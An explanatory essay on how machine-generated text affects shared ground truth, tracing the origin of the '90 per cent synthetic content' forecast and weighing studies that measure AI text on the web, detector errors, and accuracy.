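# Keeping shared ground truth when most text is machine-generated

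## What shared ground truth depends on

Shared ground truth is the facts, and the accepted ways to check them, that people who disagree can all appeal to. Two people arguing over the population of Peru can open the same encyclopedia article and follow its footnote to a census. Two programmers can look up the same answer on a public forum, and two doctors can read the same trial report. With sources like these, people can settle the facts even if they still disagree about what to do.

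Most of these sources consist of text, and until recently people wrote nearly all of it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone has been able to use a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces new text from a prompt. Text from these models now appears in encyclopedias, forums, journals and the open web. To estimate how much, researchers use detectors, software that classifies text as written by a person or a model. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) built one for *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* by having a model rewrite abstracts of scientific papers from before 2023 and comparing word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. Later abstracts with word frequencies closer to those of the rewrites were probably written with a model's help. The method almost certainly misses abstracts whose authors heavily edited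 the model's output, and detectors in general also misclassify some human writing.

Shared ground truth needs true records, ways to check them, and common knowledge that other people rely on the same records. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. If an accurate archive has no references, people who doubt it can't check its claims. Even a well-referenced archive won't help settle a dispute if each side expects the other to reject it.

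A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with a class whose instructor is running late. If every student knows this but thinks nobody else does, the fact is only mutual knowledge. It becomes common knowledge once a student says it aloud. The students learn nothing new about the instructor from the announcement, but it changes what they can do together.

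Settling a dispute has the same structure. Several reference works might serve as referee, and it makes sense to defer to one of them only if the other side will defer to it too, which in turn depends on what they expect of you. A famous public encyclopedia solves this problem partly by being famous. A chatbot's answer, however accurate, reaches one person in private, and that person cannot assume that an opponent has seen the same thing. (The infinite ladder of "everyone knows" is an idealisation, and philosophers have worked out weaker versions that real people could plausibly meet.)

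### Relying on other people's word

Readers rely on other people for most checking. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without having the evidence himself: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of the carburetor, that his irregular heartbeat has a particular medical explanation. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these, but he could not do it for all of them, and he doubts he has the mathematical ability to do it for others, such as relativity.

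He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose person A has investigated some claim, *p*, and has evidence for it. Person B has none, but has good reason to think that A has done the investigating. B may then reasonably believe *p*. B's reasons are evidence about A rather than evidence for *p*, so the case for *p* gets no stronger when B finds out about A. A chain of such appeals, however long, is therefore worthless unless it ends with someone who has evidence for *p*.

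Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team examined more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was obtained, and none could have done the experiment alone. Hardwig suggests that in such cases we may have to say that the community knows the result even though no single member does. He also points out that most footnotes citing other research are appeals to authority.

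A layperson like B can catch the more obvious quacks by asking good questions, but judging a competent-looking expert usually takes expertise that B lacks. B can ask other experts, but that only lengthens the chain. So B relies on indirect signs such as credentials, reputation, an apparent lack of bias, and the look of the work. Of these, language models most directly affect the look of the work.

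### When writing costs less than checking

A long, orderly, well-referenced text used to take time to produce, so it was some evidence, though weak, that the author had taken care. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how such signals work. A signal is informative when good senders find it easier to produce than bad ones do, so that only the good ones bother. If it becomes easy for everyone, bad senders produce it too, and it no longer distinguishes them from good ones.

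*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies how language models changed the value of written proposals on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for small jobs. Before language models, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to pay for tailoring because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and among hired workers it no longer predicted success. In a simulated market where proposals carry no information, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Total surplus fell by only 1 per cent, so the harm was mainly to able workers, who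 could no longer show their ability.

A similar change appears in science, where complex prose was always a poor guide to quality and became a misleading one in manuscripts with signs of model use. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for manuscripts without such signs, but a lower chance for manuscripts with them. The data end in June 2024 and the study cannot establish cause, but reviewers' scores at a large machine learning conference showed the same pattern.

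The philosopher Don Fallis argues that people trust video partly because faking it has been slow and expensive (summarised in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes*, 2019). In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), he argues that as fakes become easier and cheaper to make, even a genuine video carries less information. Text never had the same protection, since anyone could type a lie, although a long and plausible one took effort to write.

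The effort of checking text has not fallen nearly as fast as the effort of producing it, so backlogs can grow even if all the new text is good and true. If a group of reviewers can check 100 submissions a day and receives 80, it keeps up. If submissions then double to 160, the backlog grows by 60 a day. After 30 days it stands at 1,800, and a new submission waits 18 days for its turn. Hiring 60 per cent more reviewers at that point would stop the growth but leave the existing backlog. If submissions also become longer and each takes a quarter more time to check, the original group's capacity drops to 80 a day and the backlog grows by 80 a day.

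The small team behind curl, a free data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations, has to check every report of a security flaw that strangers send it. During 2025 and early 2026 many of these reports were machine-written junk, and the project closed its reward scheme on February 1, 2026. The junk then stopped, but the number of reports grew. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl's founder, Stenberg, wrote that 15 to 16 per cent of reports exposed a real vulnerability, a share at least as high as in 2024, while the volume was about double that of 2025. A month later, in *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and that his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

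Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) say that better vulnerability reports turned out to be more work, because a reviewer can dismiss nonsense quickly but needs hours or days to assess a plausible claim. The slides also quote an estimate by Contrast Security, a security vendor. An AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take $128,000 of engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan. Because the estimate comes from a vendor and assumes that a person reads every finding, it is best taken as an illustration.

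### Five routes of harm

Machine-generated text might damage shared ground truth through several different mechanisms. These need different remedies, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

1. False text enters the record. A model produces a fluent error or an invented reference, nobody catches it, and later readers cite it. One of the junk reports that curl received named a function that did not exist and included a made-up debugging session for a crash that never happened. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a philosophical paper on language models, describes the underlying danger as the form of knowledge circulating apart from the practices that normally justify it.

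2. Checkers fall behind. Volume does the damage here, as in the backlog example, and accurate submissions add to it as surely as false ones. Reviewers who cannot keep up must either let work wait or look at each item less carefully, and the second choice makes it easier for errors to get in.

3. Contributors leave. People who answer questions in public also add to a stock that others can use. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) sets out an economic model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which an AI answers a person's private question and adds nothing to that stock. People then make less effort, public knowledge thins, and the AI's own answers get worse because they draw on the same stock. Collapse follows only if people cut their effort sharply once the AI meets their needs. Professional norms, curiosity or institutional duty can keep them working. At curl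 the opposite of an exodus has happened so far: in Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of November 21, 2026, he reported merging code from over 200 people that year, a record, many of them with some help from AI.

4. Models learn from machine text and cite it. Developers train new models partly on the web, and chatbots look things up there. An error in one model's output can therefore return through another model looking like independent confirmation. Repeated training on such output can also cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over successive generations of models.

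5. People stop believing true records. If anything could be fake, a guilty person can call real evidence fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested this on more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals followed by invented denials. Crying "fake news" raised support for the politician when the report was in text. Against video it mostly failed.

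That last experiment only partly supports the fear that prompted it. Falsely calling a story fake news did not generally lower trust in the media, and it had mixed effects on whether people believed the scandal, so some of the gain may have come from supporters rallying behind the accused. Still, the false claims worked best against text, the medium that language models have made cheapest to produce.

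### Provenance and truth

There is a serious case that much of the concern about machine-generated text confuses provenance with truth. Provenance is the record of who or what made a text, when, and how it was changed, while truth is whether the text's claims are correct. Knowing whether a person or a model wrote a sentence does not settle whether it is true, since either can write true or false sentences.

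Curl is again a good test, because a reported flaw is either in the code or not. Many opponents of AI have urged the project to ignore machine-made reports, but Stenberg (2026) refuses in *ignore the slop*. He writes that all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months had involved AI to some extent, and that they are "typically accurate and correct", though much too wordy. Ignoring a real vulnerability because of how someone found it would leave users exposed. He adds that the tools, like human reporters, are still bad at telling an ordinary bug from a security flaw.

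Models can also find bugs that careful people have missed. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported a high-severity vulnerability in curl, which had published none of that severity since October 2023. Curl then joined the company's scanning program and received 45 findings in one delivery. As of Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of November 14, 2026, the team counted five as confirmed vulnerabilities and almost all the rest as genuine bugs. That is a good record for any reviewer, and it suggests that the effort of checking is less fixed than the backlog example assumes. If models can do part of the checking, capacity may rise along with volume.

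The human record has always contained falsehoods too. Scientists committed fraud and encyclopedias copied mistakes long before 2022. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, makes this argument about video. He notes that photographers have manipulated pictures for a long time, and argues that people who predict catastrophe underestimate how much the social norms around recordings matter. Much the same is true of text, whose readers have always relied on editors, reputations and penalties for lying.

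If readers treat machine origin as a mark of falsehood, they discount things that are true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment on a representative sample of British adults, found that an AI label made a text seem less accurate but had little effect on support for the policy it discussed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which readers preferred news articles with a human byline, even though readers who did not know the source found the computer-written articles more credible.

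All this is persuasive where a claim is verifiable, meaning that a reader can test it against a source or a proof, whoever wrote it. If a report includes a working demonstration of the flaw, its author hardly matters. But Hardwig's layperson, B, cannot test *p* and has only evidence about A. Provenance is evidence of that kind, so B loses the main evidence available without reliable knowledge of who wrote a text and how.

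A good track record gives people a reason to believe a model's answers, just as they trust thermometers without supposing that thermometers understand heat. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a community needs both reliable sources and reasons that its members can examine, and treats the second as the higher standard. If someone disputes a model's figure for the population of Peru, the model's track record gives them nothing to inspect. They need to be able to trace the figure back to the census, and they can't if the model invented the reference.

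## The forecast of 90 per cent synthetic content and what was measured

Warnings about machine-generated text often cite a forecast that 90 per cent of online content would be synthetic by 2026. The forecast comes from *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people) by Europol, the European Union's police agency. According to the report, experts estimated that up to 90 per cent "may be synthetically generated by 2026". That year is nearly over, and several teams have now measured how much of the web's text language models wrote. They found between a tenth and a third of the pages online, depending on which pages they counted, and about a third to a half of new pages and articles.

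### The trail behind the forecast

Europol supports the sentence with a single footnote, which gives no page number. It cites *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse* (2020), a book by Nina Schick, an author and adviser to AI companies. According to her biography on the website of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, the book predicts over 90 per cent by 2030, four years after Europol's date.

Schick has credited the number to other people. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, published as *#96* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she said that some experts she had been talking to expected up to 90 per cent of audiovisual content online to be synthetic by the end of the decade, which she called a "punchy stat". In *We need to talk about data*, an article for the accountants' professional body ICAEW, she again cited unnamed experts, this time for an estimate that 90 per cent of all video would be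 synthetic within five to seven years. She acknowledged that this estimate might be ambitious.

So the figure people now quote about text probably began as a forecast about video. Europol also defined synthetic media as anything that AI has generated or manipulated, which would include a photograph that a phone had automatically retouched.

Victor Riparbelli, head of Synthesia, a company Schick advises, was making such forecasts at the time. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) wrote that five years earlier he had predicted 95 per cent of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. Synthesia sells AI-generated video, so he had a commercial interest in the forecast coming true. Schick brought up the 90 per cent figure in the podcast just after praising Synthesia's work, so he may have been one of her experts, but she did not name him.

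The forecast date then moved closer, and the subject widened from video to all digital content. On November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Communicate magazine's *CIPR Conf 2022* (2022) reported that Schick had told a public relations conference to expect 90 per cent of digital content to be synthetic by 2026 rather than 2030. The magazine added that Europol's report supported her, apparently unaware that Europol's source was her own book. Seven weeks later, PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* (2023) quoted her giving the date as 2025. RightsTech's *CES* (2023) reported that she made a much weaker claim that same month, telling a panel at a technology trade show that 90 per cent of content might be AI-generated "at least in part". A later book chapter, O'Reilly's *The Impact of Synthetic Content*, credits the prediction to Europol. These sources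 are not independent, because they lead back to Schick and the experts she did not name.

Timothy Shoup of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies put the share even higher, at 99 to 99.9 per cent by 2025 to 2030, but only in a scenario where OpenAI's GPT-3 model "gets loose", according to Tech Newsday's *AI content to dominate online landscape by 2030* (2023). Riparbelli has since become vaguer. In October 2025 he conceded that the current share is hard to measure and wrote that the internet would get close to his 95 per cent "in the coming years".

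### What the share is a share of

A claim that most text is machine-generated could refer to everything anyone writes, what people and companies publish in a given month, all the pages online at one moment, or what people read. Forecasters rarely say which they mean, and the machine-generated share differs a great deal between them.

Nobody has measured what share of all writing is machine-generated, because most of what models produce goes into private chats, drafts and computer code. The best clue is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that providers report processing. Google said in October 2025 that it was handling more than 1.3 quadrillion a month, or roughly 4,000 English words a day for every person on Earth. That count includes what the models read as well as what they write, and much of the output is intermediate working that no user sees. But even if only a tenth were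 output, that would be 400 words per person per day from one company. Models probably write more text than people by now, though these figures can't prove it.

### New pages and articles

The highest measured share is for new articles. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026, covers 55,400 English articles randomly sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each article had at least 100 words, a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026, and markup that identifies it as an article to search engines. Graphite ran three commercial detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, and averaged the results. It counted an article as machine-generated if a detector attributed most of it to a model, with or without human help, or, for GPTZero, if it labelled the whole article "AI" or "mixed".

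By that measure, 36 per cent of new articles were machine-generated a year after ChatGPT's release, and 49.6 per cent were in the first quarter of 2025. The share then levelled off, at 50.9 per cent at the end of 2025 and 49.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

Graphite is a marketing agency, but it tested its detectors with some care. The detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 per cent of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed fewer than 2 per cent of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. However, the generated articles came from a simple prompt and had no human editing. Graphite also published its classifications without the web addresses, so outsiders can check its arithmetic but can't check the articles behind it.

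The result applies only to a narrow part of the web, but journalists overstated it. TechRadar covered an earlier version of the study, from October 2025, under the headline *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*. The article correctly describes the figure as a share of newly published articles, but the headline presents it as a share of the internet.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked at new websites more generally. They drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of saved web pages, aiming for 10,000 addresses a month from August 2022 to May 2025. They took the oldest saved copy of each address, kept the copies in English, and ran the longest paragraph of each through Pangram's commercial detector if it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35 per cent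 as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

The sample included at most one page from any site, so a newspaper with a million pages counted no more than a shop with a one-page site. This is a sensible way to estimate how many new websites use models, but it gives small sites a lot of weight as a measure of new text, and later measurements show that small sites use models more.

A third estimate comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 35 per cent of pages published since ChatGPT's release, using a sample from July 2026. They could date a page only if its code contained a date, and only 10 to 15 per cent of pages have one. The 35 per cent figure is therefore based on at most 1,500 pages, and dated pages are more likely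 than the average page to be news or blog posts.

### Pages already online

The web also contains a lot of text that people wrote before they had such tools. When Bestvater and colleagues included pages of every age, the share for July 2026 was 10 per cent. They sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots since January 2021 and scored them with Open Pangram, a free version of Pangram's detector. The figures of 10 and 35 per cent are consistent if roughly a quarter of the pages are new, since the detector flags only about 1 per cent of the old ones.

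*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far, covering 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that 23.6 per cent of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that a model had generated or edited. The estimates were 32.8 per cent for pages only in English and 17 per cent for pages with no English.

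A simple random sample would contain very few pages from the web's most important sites. To get enough of them, Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores each site by the number and importance of the other sites that link to it. They sampled sites from each tier, then pages from each site, and weighted the results to match the whole archive.

| Study | Pages counted | Detector | Share with machine text |
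|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 50% (mostly machine-written) |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | 35% (including AI-assisted) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35% (including AI-edited) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% (including AI-edited) |
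| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with 500 or more characters of text, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 33% (including AI-edited) |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with 500 or more characters of text, August 2026 | Open Pangram, with Binoculars where a page has English, corrected for errors | 24% (including AI-edited) |

### Correcting for a detector's errors

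The share of pages that a detector flags is not the share that models wrote. Some flags fall on human writing, and some machine text escapes. The size of the distortion depends on the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of machine text it catches, and its specificity, the share of human text it correctly leaves alone. (The false positive rate is one minus the specificity.)

Flagged pages are the machine-written ones that the detector catches plus the human-written ones that it gets wrong:

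flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Prevalence here means the true share of machine text. Solving for it gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.725 and a specificity of 0.955 flags 20 per cent of pages. The corrected prevalence is 0.155 / 0.68, or 22.8 per cent. In a sample of 1,000 pages, the detector would catch 165 of the 228 that contain machine text and wrongly flag 35 of the 772 that don't. The missed pages and wrong flags partly cancel, but when machine text is rare, there are too few missed pages to offset the wrong flags. If the same detector flagged 5 per cent of pages, the true share would be only 0.7 per cent, and about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

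Visokay and colleagues took both numbers in the example from tests of Open Pangram. The sensitivity is the detector's average on collections of machine-written English text that it had not trained on. For specificity, they used web pages from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a false alarm. The detector flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages. The rate varied by type of site, from 2.2 per cent on .edu pages to 5.2 per cent on .com pages, so raw flag rates would exaggerate the difference between universities and companies.

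Unlike the formula, the full method estimates prevalence and error rates together and lets the false positive rate vary with a page's language, length, PageRank tier and type of address. It also uses a second detector, Binoculars, on pages with any English. Unlike the first detector, Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models.

### Why two studies of the same archive disagree

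Visokay and colleagues and the Pew researchers used the same archive and the same free detector, Open Pangram, one month apart, but they report 33 and 10 per cent respectively for English pages. Correcting for detector error explains little of the gap. Open Pangram's sensitivity varied widely across the test collections, but the fitted model puts it above 90 per cent for English pages, so correcting for missed text raises the estimate only slightly.

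Most of the gap comes from which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 80 words, because detectors are unreliable on short passages and because authorship means little for pages such as login screens. That removed 42 per cent of all captured pages. The methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* mentions no such minimum. If the detector had flagged none of the dropped pages, a 32.8 per cent share of the remaining pages would fall to 19 per cent of all captured pages.

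The studies also gave the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues first extracted each page's main text, while the Pew researchers used all the text in the body of the page, including menus, cookie notices and footers. That much boilerplate can make a machine-written article look less suspicious.

The two teams also used different thresholds for flagging pages. Open Pangram gives each page a score from 0 to 1, and the Pew researchers flagged pages scoring 0.2 or more, to match Pangram's commercial detector. At that threshold, Open Pangram flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, while the other study flagged 4.5 per cent of old English-only pages. The Pew set-up was evidently more cautious, and a more cautious detector also misses more machine-generated pages.

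To try to reconcile the results, Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag 13 to 19 per cent of all English pages if they skipped the text extraction. That whole range is above Pew's 10 per cent, although they write that it "brackets" Pew's figure. The difference in thresholds is the most likely reason for the remaining gap of at least three percentage points. The teams may also have defined English pages differently. Visokay and colleagues put pages that mix English with another language in a separate group, where the share was 20 per cent.

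The higher figure is more useful for shared ground truth because it reflects who wrote the pages that have something to read. People don't settle disagreements using login screens or pages of product thumbnails. But the higher figure also depends much more on statistical assumptions.

### How far to trust the estimates

Visokay and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent for their overall estimate, which is too narrow if one doubts the assumptions behind it. A rise in flags after 2022 could mean that there is more machine text or that the detector has become worse at recognising human writing, perhaps because people have picked up phrases from chatbots. To separate the two, the model assumes that the detector's error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. In a pilot on part of the data, the researchers instead let the false positive rate drift from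 one snapshot to the next. The estimate for the latest snapshots then ranged from 9 to 22 per cent, and the researchers could not tell from the data which version was right.

The second detector, Binoculars, was also little help. It caught between 34 and 73 per cent of machine text in tests, but flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the recent web pages that Open Pangram had flagged. The researchers conclude that Binoculars is close to useless on real web pages. That is plausible, but it means their estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram.

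All four studies rely at least partly on Pangram's detectors, so a flaw in those would affect them all. Pangram gave Visokay and colleagues free use of its commercial detector and Dolezal and colleagues a research grant, though both teams report that it had no say in their work. Graphite's results offer some reassurance, because its other two detectors showed a similar trend.

Some evidence for the rise doesn't depend on detectors. Bestvater and colleagues examined pages published since ChatGPT's release and counted stylistic features that models favour. Em dashes appeared about twice as often as in early 2023, Oxford commas 63 per cent more often, and words such as "delve" and "tapestry" more than twice as often. People imitating models could account for some of this, but so many habits would be unlikely to spread so fast if models were writing hardly any of the text. The share of machine-generated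 text has therefore clearly risen, though its exact level is much less certain.

### What one flag proves

A detector can give a good estimate of the share of machine-written text across millions of pages even when its classification of any single page is unreliable. Suppose a detector catches 98 per cent of machine text and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human text. In a set of 10,000 essays, 5 per cent of them machine-written, it would flag 490 of the 500 machine-written essays and 190 of the 9,500 human ones. People would have written 28 per cent of the 680 flagged essays.

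If half the essays were machine-written, only 2 per cent of the same detector's flags would fall on human authors. A flag is therefore weakest as evidence where few people use models, and a teacher or editor needs some idea of how common machine text is among the submissions to interpret one.

Visokay and colleagues found a much lower false positive rate when they ran Pangram's newest commercial detector on 20,100 web pages from before 2022 and it flagged only two. At that rate, with 5 per cent prevalence and the same sensitivity, only about one flagged text in 500 would be human-written. But a rate measured on ordinary web pages may not hold for poetry, legal prose or writing in a second language, and users seldom know the rate for the kind of text they are checking.

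In October 2026, days after the Caine Prize for African Writing was awarded, the organisers placed the winning story under review. A journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the case was unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described it. A detector's flag is a fair reason to ask for drafts and notes, but it cannot replace them as evidence.

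### Where the machine text is, and who reads it

Machine text is least common in the parts of the web that people are most likely to use to settle disputes about facts. In the August 2026 estimates of Visokay and colleagues, it appeared on 29.5 per cent of .com pages, 14.6 per cent of .org pages, and about 6 per cent of .edu and .gov pages. The share was 11.6 per cent in the most central tier, some 900 sites that include Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 27.5 per cent in the least central tier, where typical sites belong to a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

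The two least central tiers account for 79 per cent of the growth since late 2021, but they also hold 70.5 per cent of the pages. Growth was 24 percentage points in those tiers and 16 in the rest of the web, so central sites are clearly affected too. An audit by Jenna Russell and colleagues of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 found detectable AI use in roughly 9 per cent, mostly at small local outlets.

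The share of machine-generated text in what people read is much harder to estimate. One approximation is to weight pages by PageRank, which can represent the time someone following links at random would spend on each site. A rough calculation from the shares that Visokay and colleagues published gives 16 to 21 per cent with this weighting, below the 24 per cent for all pages. People probably read even less machine-generated text on the open web, since they mostly arrive through search, and Graphite reports that machine-generated articles largely fail to appear in Google results or in ChatGPT's answers. Graphite also suspects that these articles get less traffic, but it has not measured this.

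These measurements don't cover social media posts, messages, anything behind a login, or chatbot answers, which are all machine text. About half of American adults use chatbots and 24 per cent do so daily, according to the Pew surveys that Bestvater and colleagues cite. People who ask a chatbot most of their questions may already be reading mostly machine text, regardless of how much of the web is synthetic.

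Machines therefore produce most text only if all output is counted, published or not, and even that is an inference. New English articles are split about evenly between human and machine writing, and people wrote most of the pages now online. As a forecast about text on the web, 90 per cent by 2026 was badly wrong. Schick's 2021 version was about audiovisual content by the end of the decade, so studies of text cannot test it, and the forecast period does not end for several years.

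### Projecting the trend

Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with machine text grew by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. If the later rate continued, the share would reach half in late 2029 and 90 per cent in late 2034. Among English-only pages, the share is growing by 10.8 points a year and would reach half in early 2028 at that rate.

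Graphite's plateau suggests the opposite. The pages online are a mix of old and new. If half of new pages are machine-generated and that proportion stays fixed, the machine-generated share of all pages will rise towards half as old pages disappear, but never exceed it. Its growth should also slow, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that growth nearly doubled.

Both results could still be right, because Graphite counted only dated English articles. The faster growth may be in the pages it left out, such as shop listings and small-business websites, whose owners have little reason to write their own text if a model will do it. Graphite suspects that publishers held back from publishing machine-generated articles once they saw them doing badly in search.

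The plateau may also be partly an illusion. Graphite tested its detectors only on unedited articles, so if more writers now rework a model's draft before publishing it, the detectors may be missing a growing amount of machine text. Applying the methods of Visokay and colleagues only to pages that are new in each snapshot would help settle this by showing whether the share among new pages of all kinds has levelled off too.

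## Whether the web became less accurate: the Internet Archive study

Models could write a third of new websites without making the web less reliable, as long as their text is as accurate as the human text around it. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether machine text makes the web less accurate, along with five other common fears about it. As its share rose, new pages became more alike in content and more cheerful, but the researchers found no significant rise in false claims. However, their accuracy test was too small to detect even a fairly large effect.

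### Six fears and how the researchers measured them

For each of their 33 monthly samples of new websites, the researchers calculated an overall AI score with Pangram's detector and one measure of each fear. They then calculated the correlation between the AI score and each measure across the months. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least that far from zero if no real correlation existed, and the researchers counted anything below 0.05 as significant. They also surveyed American adults on whether they shared each fear.

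| Fear | Monthly measurement | Correlation with AI score | p-value | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas | Average similarity in meaning between pairs of pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| More false claims | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicted | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
| Artificially cheerful writing | Share of pages that a classifier rated positive | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
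| Fewer links to sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| Longer text with less in it | How much a compression program could shrink the text | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| One uniform style | Overlap in three-character sequences between pairs of pages | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

The two significant results would also pass the stricter threshold of about 0.008 that statisticians often use for six tests at once. To measure similarity in meaning, a program converted each page into 384 numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same meaning, pairs of flagged pages averaged 0.070 and pairs of other pages averaged 0.053. The average for flagged pages is a third higher, but both averages are so low that two random pages from either group have almost nothing in common. The measure also reflects subject matter more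 than opinion, so the difference is weak evidence that viewpoints are disappearing.

The difference in tone is much larger. The researchers ran the first 500 characters of each page through a sentiment classifier trained on tweets. Flagged pages had an average positive score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the rest.

Some of the null results may come from crude measurements. Three-character sequences depend heavily on a page's topic and vocabulary, and would barely reflect a change in rhythm or tone. Bestvater and colleagues directly counted em dashes and words that models favour, and did find models' habits spreading. The link count included every link left after the researchers removed menus, headers and footers, so a shop's link to its own products counted as much as a citation. Compression measures how repetitive a text is but not how long it is, and length was half of that fear.

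### How people checked the claims

To test accuracy, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 6,000 characters of a page's text. The model extracted up to five specific factual claims, such as dates and statistics, and left out opinions, predictions and vague statements.

Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, then checked the claims from five pages each. They searched established news, government and academic sites, and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or having conflicting evidence. They took 41 minutes on average, or about 100 seconds per claim for someone with the full 25 claims. The monthly error rate was the share of claims they marked as refuted.

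Fifty people checked up to 25 claims each, for a maximum of 1,250 checks. They covered fewer different claims than that because about a fifth of the assignments overlapped. Spread evenly over 33 months, that is no more than 38 checks a month, from seven or eight pages. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* also notes that this is a small sample compared with the roughly 10,000 addresses a month in the full study. Dolezal and colleagues do not report how many claims people checked, what share were false, or how often two checkers agreed.

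### What the accuracy test could have detected

The correlation between machine text and error over 33 months was −0.19, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.50 to 0.16. This may not rule out a strong link, because monthly error rates based on 38 claims vary a lot by chance, and that variation pulls any correlation towards zero.

Suppose 5 per cent of claims on human-written pages are false and 10 per cent on machine-written ones, while the machine-written share rises steadily from zero to 35 per cent. The true error rate across all pages then rises from 5 to 6.75 per cent. A single month's measured rate would typically be off by nearly four percentage points, more than twice that rise. The expected correlation between the machine-written share and the measured error rate is only about 0.13, while a study of 33 months needs at least 0.34 for significance. Such a study would have about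 a one-in-nine chance of detecting the effect, even though claims on machine-written pages are false twice as often.

For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, the underlying correlation would have to be about 0.47. Under the same assumptions, around 30 per cent of claims on machine-written pages would have to be false, six times the human rate. This calculation overstates the study's ability to detect an effect, because it treats every claim as independent, and a careless page is likely to contain several errors.

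The researchers could have learned more from the same checks by comparing flagged pages directly with the others. In this example, about 220 of the 1,250 claims would come from machine-written pages, and the comparison would detect a doubling about two-thirds of the time. Dolezal and colleagues report such comparisons for tone and similarity, but not for accuracy.

The test also missed errors that nobody could refute. If a model generates a false detail about the history of a small town, a checker will probably find nothing to confirm or refute it and mark it as lacking evidence. Such claims can even make a page look more accurate. If one of a page's four claims is refuted, adding a fifth that nobody can verify lowers its error rate from 25 to 20 per cent. Dolezal told 404 Media, a technology news site, that AI may be "quietly increasing the volume of unverifiable claims", according to The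 Decoder. The test also missed omissions. A health page can leave out a dangerous drug interaction even if every sentence on it is true.

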